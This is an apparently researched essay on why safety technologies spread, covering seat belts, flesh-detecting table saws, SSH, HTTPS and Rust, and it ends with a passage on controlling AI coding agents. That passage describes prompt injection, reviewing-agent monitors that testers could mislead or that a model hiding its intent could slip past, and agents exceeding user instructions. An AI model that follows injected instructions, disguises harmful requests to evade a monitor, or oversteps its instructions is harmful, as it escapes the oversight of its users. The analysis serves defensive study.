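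By 1987, more than half the states had passed seat belt laws, and national belt use had reached about 42 percent. By 2024 it was about 91 percent. The laws cannot be the only reason for the increase, since around three-quarters of people wear belts even in New Hampshire, which has never required adults to. But nothing else changed fast enough in the mid-1980s to explain why use tripled in about four years.

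### The saw that stops

About 49,000 Americans a year need medical treatment after touching a table saw's spinning blade, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). About 9 percent of these injuries are amputations. Around 2000, Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer and physicist in Oregon, invented SawStop, a way to prevent most of these injuries.

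The saw puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than wood, so the signal changes when a finger touches the teeth. This sets off a brake that jams the blade within a few milliseconds, and the blade's momentum pulls it down below the table. In the commission's tests, with an artificial finger moving at one metre per second (one millimetre per millisecond), SawStop left cuts 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep, shallow enough to heal with simple care. Setting off the brake uses up a cartridge and can damage the blade. Aluminium or very wet wood can also set it off, so the saw has a bypass mode.

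Manufacturers admired Gass's saw brake but did not buy it, for reasons Mayer (2001) reports in *Safety Isn't Always Top Priority*. Scott Box of Delta Machinery, a leading saw maker, said that safety was "not a barnburner" for sales, and that schools were usually the only customers for the company's $300 protective guard. Gass thought the brake would add about 15 percent to a saw's price, but Box feared it could raise the price of a $170 saw to $300. Some woodworkers said they wanted to stay afraid of the blade because fear kept them careful.

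Liability also discouraged the companies. If a manufacturer put the brake on its expensive saws, anyone hurt by one of its cheap saws could use that as evidence that a safer design existed, and so could people suing its competitors. Court records and testimony showed that companies worried about this, according to IRE's *After More Than a Decade and Thousands of Disfiguring Injuries*, a summary of an investigation into the industry. SawStop later alleged that the companies had agreed in October 2001 that all of them would adopt such technology or none would, as Midpage's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc* (2015) records. An appeals court let SawStop's boycott claim go ahead in 2015 but ended the case three years later because SawStop had sued too late, according to Justia's *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018), so the courts never settled whether there had been an agreement.

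Gass and his partners began selling their own saws in 2004, which gave injured people the evidence the manufacturers had feared. Carlos Osorio, who had removed the guard, hurt his hand on a light, cheap Ryobi saw that his employer had bought. He argued that the saw was defective partly because it could not detect flesh, and a jury awarded him $1.5 million in 2010. Ryobi's lawyers objected that the verdict would drive all light, cheap saws off the market, but Judge Gorton refused to overturn it (*Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc. et al*). Overlawyered's *Jury* (2010) quotes a count of more than 50 similar cases then pending. Ryobi won one of them in 2012, but an appeals court reversed the result because Ryobi's lawyer had argued improperly (Wheeler, *SawStop Table Saw Litigation*, 2014). The lawsuits did not persuade the industry to adopt the brake. Table saws probably bring in less than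 1 percent of the largest manufacturers' revenue, so even an occasional $1.5 million verdict may have cost them less than redesigning their saws.

Buyers also had reason to underrate the risk. Based on the Consumer Product Safety Commission's figures, a portable bench saw has about a 1 in 18 chance of causing an injury that needs treatment during its ten-year life, and about a 1 in 200 chance of causing an amputation, so its owner will most likely never see it hurt anybody. The commission valued the injuries that a safer bench saw would prevent at $3,153 over its life, compared with a price increase of $285 to $700. More than two-thirds of the commission's injury costs were for pain and suffering, based on jury awards. Sceptics might discount those costs, but without them the benefit would still be roughly $980, more than the extra price. The brake was therefore worth having for the average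 buyer, though someone who uses a saw twice a year might reasonably disagree.

### Patents and the end of the table saw rule

Gass and his colleagues asked the commission to require such a system in April 2003. The commission began work on a rule in 2011, proposed one in 2017 and revised it in 2023. The rule would have limited the cut in a test finger to 3.5 millimetres and let manufacturers decide how. Only about 66 of the 437 comments on the 2017 version supported regulation. Some opponents owned a SawStop but thought other people should be free to choose.

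The more serious objection was that the rule could force every manufacturer to deal with one company, SawStop, which had more than 100 patents. In 2015 Bosch introduced a saw that used a small explosive charge to pull the blade down without damaging anything, but SawStop got the government to block its import in 2017. Manufacturers' comments, reported in ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*, accused SawStop of using the threat of regulation to demand excessive royalties and quoted Gass saying it had "tried to patent everything that we could".

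SawStop promised in 2024 to give up one key patent on the day a rule took effect. Three months later it sued Felder, an Austrian company that the commission's staff had named as a possible competitor. Two members of the commission, Feldman and Dziak (2024), cited the lawsuit as evidence of SawStop's real intentions in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop’s Intention to Act as a “Gatekeeper”*.

The 2023 proposal gave manufacturers three years to comply, partly to let them develop alternatives. But the Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* argues that patent law prevented its members from even building prototypes until the essential patents expired. The commission had no power to order SawStop to license its patents. Janney's coupler had spread under a mandate after he gave up his rights to its shape, and Volvo had let other car makers use its 1959 patent on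 the three-point seat belt for free. SawStop's offer covered less and came more than twenty years after the first negotiations.

The commission announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the rule. According to the formal notice in the Federal Register (2025), the withdrawal took effect on 29 September, and any future attempt would need a new proposal. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Acting Chairman Feldman Highlights Key Safety Accomplishments of President Trump’s CPSC* now credits the withdrawal with preventing a monopoly. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* notes that Felder and Altendorf already sell saws with different safety systems, which weakens the case that SawStop controlled every possible design. But these are large professional machines, and Felder's cost more than $25,000, so they are of little use to someone choosing among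 $200 saws.

### Which accidents lead to laws, and which laws lead to use

The United States required positive train control (PTC) and dropped the table saw rule, even though regulators estimated that PTC would cost about twenty times its benefits and that the saw rule's benefits would far exceed its costs. Saws cause more than 4,000 amputations a year, but the injuries happen one at a time, to people whom others can blame for carelessness. The Chatsworth train collision made national news and killed 25 people at once, 24 of them passengers who had done nothing wrong.

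A disaster alone was not enough to produce a mandate. Collisions in Maryland killed 16 people at Chase in 1987 and 11 at Silver Spring in 1996, but neither led Congress to require PTC nationwide. Before the September 2008 crash, both houses had passed versions of a rail safety bill, and railroads had tested the equipment. The crash gave Congress a reason to finish quickly, which left little time to argue about the cost.

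The coupler law followed years of steady casualties rather than a single disaster, and it succeeded partly because the industry had already agreed on a standard. "C2 by '92", the computer security mandate, similarly required something close to what vendors already sold. Saw makers had reached no such agreement on flesh detection, and proposals to add it to their voluntary standard failed in 2015 and 2016.

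Equipment can go unused even when a requirement succeeds in getting it installed, as seat belts did for years. Saw guards are another example. Since 2010 the industry's standard has required new table saws to come with an improved guard that users can easily take off and put back. The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates that emergency departments treated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no significant trend in either the number of injuries or the rate per saw. In a set of accidents that the industry analysed, more than half of the injured people whose saws had the new guard had taken it off. Some cuts are impossible with the guard on, and it blocks the view of the blade. Gass told Mayer that he had not used a guard in years.

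However, one study by the commission found the risk of injury about seven times higher on saws without the new guard. But the study covered only one year, and people who bought newer saws may have been more careful. If the guards worked that well, total injuries should have fallen as the guards became more common.

The automatic coupler, PTC and SawStop's brake all avoid this problem because nobody has to decide to use them each time. The coupler also made the brakeman's job easier. SawStop's bypass mode switches itself off whenever the user restarts the saw, so a user who forgets about it is still protected, unlike someone who forgets a seat belt or a guard.

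The interlock also made protection the default, but it did so by preventing people from driving, including careful drivers. Belt laws interfered much less with each trip, and police could enforce them by looking through the windscreen. Nobody inspects home workshops for missing guards, so a rule to protect people there has to change how the saw is built.

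## Security technologies that were adopted, and what differed

SSH, HTTPS and the programming language Rust all displaced something less safe that millions of people already used, and none needed a general law like those requiring couplers and seat belt use. Each can also be compared with a similar case in which adoption was much weaker. Encrypted file transfer lagged behind SSH, HTTPS itself was little used for its first fifteen years, and Cyclone, an earlier safe language, remained a research project.

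### SSH and telnet

In the early 1990s, people mostly logged in to remote computers with telnet, rsh or similar tools. Telnet sent everything unencrypted, so anyone who could record traffic on the same network could collect passwords. After an attacker did this at his university, the Finnish researcher Tatu Ylönen wrote SSH, which encrypts the whole session, and released it in July 1995. By the end of that year, SSH had about 20,000 users, and Ylönen was getting about 150 emails a day asking for help. By the end of 2000, it had about two million users.

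SSH needs software at both ends of a connection, but it was worth having even with few adopters. Rosasco and Larochelle (2003), in *How and Why More Secure Technologies Succeed in Legacy Markets*, explain that most people had accounts on only a few machines, and many had just one, so they benefited once those machines ran SSH, regardless of how many others did. One administrator could install the server, tell the users to switch, and give the organisation nearly all the benefit at once. Ozment and Schechter add that administrators could announce the change through ordinary office channels, so users knew which servers ought to identify themselves.

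The administrators who had to install SSH were also the ones harmed by stolen passwords. On a shared Unix machine, an attacker with one user's password could often go on to take over the whole system, and the administrator would have to clean up. SSH also made it easier to assign blame, because with telnet nobody could tell whether a user had been careless with a password or somebody had read it off the network.

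Switching to SSH took little effort because Ylönen had designed it as a direct replacement for rsh and its relatives, with much the same commands. SSH also saved some work by automatically adjusting the settings needed to display a remote program's windows on the user's own screen, which people had previously done by hand in every session. The security gain was also easy to state, so buyers did not face the "market for lemons" that Anderson describes.

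Thaler and Aboba compare SSH with its rivals. One way to secure telnet required a central Kerberos server to vouch for users, and IPsec required organisations to set up keys in advance. Both offered protection comparable to SSH's but were much harder to deploy, and the burden could fall on people who gained nothing directly. SSH spread even though its first version had a weakness that let an attacker sit between user and server, which the second version addressed.

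Rosasco and Larochelle consider the open standard a key reason for SSH's success, because it let many people write compatible programs, but Thaler and Aboba record that the specification became open only later. Openness probably mattered more to SSH's growth from thousands of users to millions than to its early adoption, since the free version, OpenSSH, appeared in 1999 after Ylönen's company had tightened its licences.

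FTP, the usual way to transfer files, exposed passwords just as telnet did. Several encrypted replacements existed by 2003, two of them supplied with SSH itself, but most people still used FTP. Rosasco and Larochelle point to several differences:

- The replacements offered no new convenience, and few had a graphical interface.
- Rival products were often incompatible with each other.
- Many people had FTP accounts on machines where they were not allowed to log in, and it was hard to set up SSH to permit one without the other.
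- A stolen FTP password usually harmed only its owner, so administrators had less reason to act.

Any of these could have been decisive, and one pair of cases is not enough to tell which was. The replacements were also newer than SSH. FTP did eventually fall out of use, and Chrome and Firefox removed support for it in 2021.

### HTTPS in its first fifteen years

Netscape introduced the encryption behind HTTPS in 1994. A website could protect its visitors as soon as it adopted HTTPS, even if no other site had, because their browsers already supported it. Yet in 2006 Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates in total, when .com alone had 40 million names. Most sites that used HTTPS belonged to shops and financial institutions, partly because Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to have it.

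Everyone else had to buy a certificate for between $20 and almost $1,000, install it, and pay for the extra computing. Ozment and Schechter describe the card companies' rule as a partial mandate that failed to push HTTPS past its tipping point. But a blog's owner gained very little from shops encrypting their pages, so the rule's effect unsurprisingly stopped at the businesses it covered.

### Firesheep and Snowden

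Google made HTTPS the default for Gmail in 2010, after attacks from China, according to New America's *Case Study #1*. Many other services encrypted only the login page. After login, the site gave the browser a session identifier, a code that the browser sent unencrypted with every later request to identify the user.

Firesheep, a free browser add-on released in October 2010, collected these codes from shared Wi-Fi and listed the accounts they belonged to. Clicking on an account logged the attacker in as its owner. Specialists had known about the attack for years, but Firesheep let anyone in a café carry it out. Senator Chuck Schumer demonstrated it at his local coffee shop. Esguerra, writing for EFF, relayed the argument that the real problem was the websites' missing encryption, not public Wi-Fi.

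Facebook began offering HTTPS as an option in 2011. Facebook's *Secure browsing by default* (2013) reports that adoption reached about 35 percent before the company started moving everyone to HTTPS. That is very high for an optional security setting, and several times the share of university email users in Stransky and colleagues' study who had ever tried S/MIME or PGP, but most Facebook users still had not turned it on. Once HTTPS was the default, it covered virtually all traffic to the main site and 80 percent of traffic to the mobile site.

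The change took years of engineering. Setting up an encrypted connection required two extra round trips between the user and Facebook's servers. This added about 40 milliseconds for someone in Vancouver but 600 for someone in Jakarta, so Facebook put equipment closer to its users and let browsers resume earlier connections. It also gave outside developers 150 days to encrypt the applications they ran inside Facebook's pages.

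In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Later documents showed that the National Security Agency had tapped the private links between large companies' data centres. New America argues that these revelations made the slow adoption of encryption much faster, because the companies feared losing foreign customers. In 2014 Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many other companies, turned on HTTPS for every site it served.

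Snowden's disclosures surely sped up adoption, but some of the most important work had started earlier. Facebook's change came less than two months after the first disclosures, but the company had been working on it for years. The two groups that created Let's Encrypt began working together in May 2013, a month before the disclosures.

### Free certificates from Let's Encrypt

Small websites still had to get a certificate. Aas, Barnes and colleagues report in *Let's Encrypt* that in 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for one domain. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate, and had to repeat the work every year or so. About one certificate in five expired before its owner replaced it.

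Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated the work:

1. Software on the web server asks for a certificate for example.com.
2. Let's Encrypt sends back a random code.
3. The software publishes the code at an agreed address on example.com.
4. Let's Encrypt fetches the code, which confirms that whoever asked controls the site.
5. Let's Encrypt issues the certificate, and the software installs it and gets a new one before it expires 90 days later.

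Aas and colleagues argue that the low price and the automation depended on each other. A nonprofit could not afford to give away millions of certificates if its staff had to check each one. A company hosting millions of websites would have found it hard to automate certificate orders if it had to pay for them. About 200 hosting companies built the process into their services. As a result, many site owners got HTTPS without doing anything. Let's Encrypt spent about $3 million in 2018, and by January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names.

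Browsers accept certificates only from authorities they already trust, and a new authority can wait years to become trusted. Let's Encrypt avoided the delay by getting IdenTrust, an established authority, to vouch for it, so its certificates worked in almost every browser from the start. DANE, the scheme for publishing keys through DNSSEC, required changes to browsers before it could work in them.

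Aas and colleagues, who built Let's Encrypt, credit it with much of the growth in HTTPS. Based on their figures, this seems truer of websites than of web traffic. About 35 percent of the encrypted sites among the top million used Let's Encrypt in early 2019, but its certificates protected only about 3.7 percent of new secure connections in a test version of Firefox that September. The largest sites used other certificate authorities, and most of the increase in encrypted page loads came from those sites.

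### Pressure from browsers

Websites had other reasons to switch to HTTPS. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, notes that browsers had begun to reserve some features for encrypted sites. In 2016, for example, Chrome stopped giving unencrypted pages the user's location, so a site that used it to show nearby restaurants needed HTTPS even if its owner didn't care about security. Google's search engine also ranked encrypted sites very slightly higher, and the White House required HTTPS on federal websites.

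Warnings became stronger over time:

| Date | What the browser did |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | Chrome and Firefox warned about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers |
| 2018 | Chrome labelled all unencrypted pages "Not secure" |
| 2022 | Chrome offered a setting that asks permission before opening an unencrypted site |
| 2026 | Chrome turned this setting on, first for users of its enhanced protection and then for everyone |

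*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced the last of these steps in October. In 2015, when 55 to 70 percent of page loads were unencrypted, such a warning would have interrupted people all day, and they would have learned to click past it or changed browsers. When Google tested the setting in 2025, the median user saw less than one warning a week. Browser makers could therefore be strict only with the last few sites, after other pressures had moved most of the web to HTTPS.

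Browser makers now have considerable power over website owners. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, published on 3 December 2026, gives sites until 15 March 2027 to replace certificates from authorities that use a particular type of key. After that, Chrome will show a full-page warning to visitors of sites that haven't replaced them.

### How much of the web is encrypted

The share of pages loaded over HTTPS rose quickly for about five years and then levelled off. The global figures below come from SecurityWeek and ISRG (2019), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt. The Chrome figures come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

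| Date | Measure | Page loads over HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Chrome, range across platforms | About 30–45% |
| December 2015 | Global | 39% |
| June 2017 | Global | 58% |
| Early 2020 | Global | 81% |
| Around 2020 | Chrome, range across platforms | About 95–99% |
| October 2025 | Chrome, public sites only | Nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows, over 99% on Android and Mac |

The two figures for 2020 differ partly because they cover different people and count pages differently. Felt and colleagues show how much counting can matter with an example of two users who visit the same nine unencrypted pages from a Google search, which is encrypted. Alice opens the pages in separate tabs, so only one of her ten page loads is encrypted. Bob uses one window and returns to Google before each new page, so half of his page loads are encrypted.

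Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Including these addresses lowers the encrypted share of Linux traffic from nearly 97 percent to 84 percent. A certificate authority cannot confirm who owns 192.168.0.1, because millions of separate networks use that address.

The causes of the move to HTTPS overlapped too much for anyone to measure how much each contributed. But throughout, people browsing didn't have to do anything, and after 2015 most website owners had to do very little.

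### Cyclone and Rust

Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not, are among the oldest and most dangerous software flaws. Suppose a program reserves space for a name of 16 letters and then copies in 40 without checking. The other 24 overwrite whatever is stored next. If that includes the address of the code the program will run next, an attacker can choose letters that redirect the program. Another common error is using memory after the program has released it for other uses.

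Most operating systems are written in C and C++, which leave programmers to prevent these errors themselves. Java prevents them, but relies on a garbage collector, which searches for unused memory while the program runs. The collector makes Java a poor choice for the lowest layers of an operating system.

Around 2001, researchers at Cornell University and AT&T Labs began to develop Cyclone, a safe version of C that looked much like the original. Some of its pointers, the values that record where data is stored, also recorded the size of that space. A program copying 40 letters into a space for 16 would therefore stop at the seventeenth. Cyclone's compiler also tracked which region of memory each pointer referred to and rejected programs that might use a pointer after its region had been freed.

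Cyclone addressed a real threat. The Code Red worm in 2001 and the Slammer worm in 2003 both spread by writing past the end of a reserved space in memory. But to use Cyclone, companies would have had to annotate and partly rewrite their C programs, some of which would then have run more slowly. They would also have depended on a compiler from a research team with no duty to maintain it. The team released its last version in 2006 and moved on to other work. Meanwhile, compilers and operating systems gained less burdensome defences that made errors in ordinary C harder to exploit. These are the most likely reasons Cyclone failed, though there is no good study of why potential users turned it down.

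Rust adopted some of Cyclone's ideas. Graydon Hoare began it as a personal project in 2006, Mozilla later sponsored it as a safer language for building browsers, and version 1.0 came out in 2015. In Rust, each piece of data has one owner. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, and the compiler checks that no borrower uses it after the owner has released it. Because most of this checking happens before the program runs, Rust needs no garbage collector and runs about as fast as C++. The same rules prevent bugs that occur when two parts of a program change the same data at once, which are common even when no one is attacking the program. Rust also came with a good tool for finding and installing other people's code.

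Google uses Rust for new parts of Android and leaves most of the old C++ in place. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. According to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), memory safety vulnerabilities made up less than 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. By then Google's Android engineers were adding slightly more Rust than C++, net of deleted lines.

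Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The comparison is rough, because people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. But even if Google had missed nine out of ten vulnerabilities in the Rust code, the rate would still be about 500 times lower.

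Rust also seems to have made development faster:

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions before a change is accepted | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Medium and large changes that engineers later had to undo | About one-quarter the rate |

Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size made by overlapping groups of engineers. But Google did not assign the languages at random, and engineers may have chosen Rust for work that suited it. Vander Stoep also works on the team that promotes Rust, though the differences in review time and reversals are probably too large for this to explain them all.

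Cyclone was closer to C than Rust is, so familiarity can't explain why Rust was adopted and Cyclone wasn't. A company could start using Rust in new code without converting the old, and had reasons besides security to want it. Cyclone could also work alongside ordinary C, but it offered little except safety, and no large organisation needed it for its own products.

### Scoring the cases

The table below scores the main cases from the point of view of whoever had to act, such as railroads for couplers and websites for privacy signals. "Gain alone" means an adopter benefits even if nobody else adopts. "Effort" includes money and lost revenue. The gatekeeper column also counts mandates.

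| Case | Felt problem | Gain alone | Effort | Fit with existing systems | Gatekeeper or mandate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-assurance operating systems | Partly | Yes | High | Partly | No | Little used |
| KeyKOS and EROS | Partly | Yes | High | Poor | No | Little used |
| Capsicum | Partly | Yes | Medium | Good | No | Little used |
| BGPsec | Partly | No | High | Poor | No | Little used |
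| DNSSEC signing | No | Partly | High | Partly | Partly | Little used |
| PGP and S/MIME | No | No | High | Partly | No | Little used |
| P3P | No | No | High | Partly | Partly | Little used |
| Do Not Track | No | No | Medium | Good | No | Little used |
| Flesh-detecting saws | No | Partly | High | Partly | No | Little used |
| Encrypted file transfer, to 2003 | Partly | Yes | Medium | Poor | No | Little used |
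| Cyclone | Yes | Yes | High | Partly | No | Little used |
| HTTPS outside commerce, 2006 | No | Yes | Medium | Good | No | Little used |
| Seat belts before laws on wearing them | No | Yes | Low | Good | No | Little used |
| Seat belt interlock | No | Yes | Medium | Poor | Yes | Repealed |
| Improved saw guards | No | Yes | Medium | Poor | Yes | Often removed |
| Global Privacy Control | No | No | Medium | Good | Yes | Partly obeyed |
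| C2 operating systems | Partly | Yes | Medium | Good | Yes | Widely used |
| Route origin authorisations | Partly | Yes | Low | Good | Partly | Widely used |
| WhatsApp encryption | No | No | Low | Good | Yes | Widely used |
| Couplers and air brakes | No | No | High | Poor | Yes | Widely used |
| Positive train control | No | Partly | High | Poor | Yes | Widely used |
| Seat belts after laws on wearing them | No | Yes | Low | Good | Yes | Widely used |
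| WEP | Partly | Yes | Low | Good | No | Widely used |
| SSH | Yes | Yes | Low | Good | Partly | Widely used |
| HTTPS since 2020 | Partly | Yes | Low | Good | Yes | Widely used |
| Rust in Android | Yes | Yes | Medium | Good | Yes | Widely used in new code |

The clearest difference between the widely used and little-used technologies was whether they had a gatekeeper or mandate. Seven of the ten widely used technologies fully had one, and none of the thirteen little-used ones did. The next clearest difference was effort. Six of the ten took little effort, compared with one of the thirteen. Couplers and positive train control are the only technologies that spread despite taking a lot of effort, and the law required both.

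WEP, SSH and route origin authorisations spread without a full mandate. All three benefited adopters even if nobody else used them, took little effort, worked with existing systems and addressed a problem that adopters at least partly felt. None of the little-used technologies had all four advantages. Seat belts came closest, but most drivers did not feel the danger.

Seven of the little-used technologies also benefited an adopter even if no one else adopted them, so that benefit was not enough to bring wide use. But every technology in the table that spread widely either offered it or was pushed by a gatekeeper or a law. This supports the weight that Thaler and Aboba give to incremental deployability.

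Mandates can look more important than they were, because lawmakers and companies tend to require things that already seem achievable. Railroads had agreed on a coupler before Congress acted, and Chrome waited until few unencrypted sites were left. The gatekeeper column therefore partly reflects success that was already under way, and a mandate might not have rescued BGPsec, which existing routers could not run. Some mandates also failed, including those for the seat belt interlock and improved saw guards.

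Comparing the same or nearly the same technology under different conditions gives better evidence than counting rows in the table. Only the mandate column changes between seat belts before and after laws required wearing them, or between Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control. Seat belt use rose sharply after the laws took effect. Many websites began to obey Global Privacy Control, but many still do not.

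Twenty-six rows are too few to establish a general rule about adoption. Five factors with three possible scores each allow 243 combinations, and some of the rows describe the same technology at two dates. The cases are also better documented than ordinary failures usually are. The scores are judgements made with knowledge of how each case ended. Capsicum, for example, scores "medium" for effort because developers have to adapt each program to it. Someone who thought that work was easy would score it "low", and the little-used group would then include a technology with all four advantages.

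## Adoption of tools for controlling AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a command line or an email account, until it finishes a task. The best evidence on how people control agents comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer. Three of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the code editor Cursor. Unless restricted, a coding agent has all its user's permissions, so it can delete anything the user can.

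### Approval prompts

The simplest way to control an agent is to make it ask the user first. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this looked workable because most users were programmers who could tell what a command would do. But they approved about 93 percent of requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

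Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. According to the same post, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work. They may reject a plan just because they want something different, but they evidently read some of what the agent shows them.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and social media, and respondents probably overstated how careful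 they are.

Anthropic paid for a more direct test. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so ordinary users may refuse more often. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it wanted to replace the prompts. Neither point explains why refusals became less common as sessions went on.

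Herley's way of judging security advice can be used to estimate roughly what such prompts are worth. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure) and each request takes five seconds to answer. Users who catch 13.6 percent of the dangerous requests would have to answer about 7,350 requests, which takes about ten hours, for each dangerous one they stop. That time is worth spending to save a company's database, but not to save a file that the user could restore in a minute.

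Many users of coding agents avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have either switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which allows almost everything because a Python program can do nearly anything its user can.

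### Sandboxes

A sandboxed agent can run commands freely and needs approval only to reach something outside the sandbox, such as another file or the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut approval requests by 84 percent in the company's internal use. Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) reports that sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures come from different products and users, so they do not show which sandbox is better.

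| Product | On by default? | Published effect or uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | 84% fewer approval requests inside Anthropic |
| Codex | Yes, with network access off | About 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox in an OpenAI sample |
| Cursor | Not stated | A third of requests on supported systems run in the sandbox |
| Zed, a code editor | Yes, for the agent's terminal and web requests | None |

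The entries for Codex and Zed come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and an announcement by Zed. Only Cursor's entry gives a figure for customer use. By that figure, two-thirds of eligible requests still ran without a sandbox when Betts and colleagues wrote in February 2026.

Much of the work falls on the people who build the sandbox. Betts and colleagues spent three months building versions for three operating systems. On Macs they relied on a tool that Apple had deprecated in 2016, because virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory. Windows had no suitable tools for general programming work, so they ran the Linux sandbox there. They also had to teach the agent about the sandbox, because at first it kept repeating commands that the sandbox had blocked.

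Sandboxing gives users configuration work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "safe but high-maintenance", since someone has to set up each new ability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Stronger isolation can also conflict with other security tools. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, and corporate security teams complained that their software could not monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets them export event logs afterwards, but concedes that these do not replace live monitoring.

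Buyers may also struggle to tell a good sandbox from a bad one, which is Anderson's "market for lemons" problem. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, so it is hard to know how far to trust them. Buyers need that documentation because a sandbox may cover only some of an agent's actions. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, for example, covers shell commands, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent's own file tools and the outside tools it connects to still run directly on the user's machine.

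### Letting software approve the requests

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began replacing the person who approves requests with another AI model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's version. When Codex requests an action outside its sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request, the user's instructions and the security policy, then allows or refuses the action.

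In an illustration using 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Instead, a reviewing agent allowed 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The reviewing agent therefore approves about 99 percent of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users do. Its value depends on whether it refuses the right ones. In OpenAI's tests, it caught 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers sometimes misled it, and that it would not reliably stop a model deliberately hiding its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary.

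Anthropic's auto mode works similarly and blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the company had shown to its paid testers. It did less well on 52 real cases from inside Anthropic in which Claude had done more than the user wanted, missing 17 percent. When Anthropic published that figure in March, it said auto mode was a big improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. It has since improved the system, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

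Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code as a preview on 24 March and made it available to all users on 10 July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI reported in April that Auto-review mode accounted for most of its own staff's use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text processed.

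Anthropic chose the default, as WhatsApp did with encryption, so high use of auto mode would be weak evidence of how much users wanted protection. Some early business customers did choose auto mode, mostly to save effort. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were bypassing the checks. Anthropic says that business users of auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, although the most active programmers may have switched first.

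### CaMeL and the price of limiting authority

An agent that reads a web page or an email may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in it. This attack, called prompt injection, makes the agent a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proposed a defence called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an agent to find an invoice and email the total to an accountant:

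1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program with three steps: find the invoice, extract the total and send it.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and extracts the total. Hidden text in the invoice might make it return a wrong number, but cannot add a step to the program.
3. An interpreter, an ordinary piece of software, runs the program. It labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it.
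4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. It could refuse to send the email, or ask the user, if the accountant's address had come from the invoice.

Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities. The labels travel with the data, whereas in KeyKOS, programs held the capabilities. In both systems, ordinary software enforces the limits, so a model that an attacker has manipulated cannot override them.

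In the original tests, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Later work confirms that it is both strong and expensive. *AutoDojo* (2026) found it the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models tested. *CapLite* (2026) compared several defences on 15 small models, which do worse than large ones even without any defence:

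| Defence | Tokens per task | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 17,100 | About 29% | 0 |
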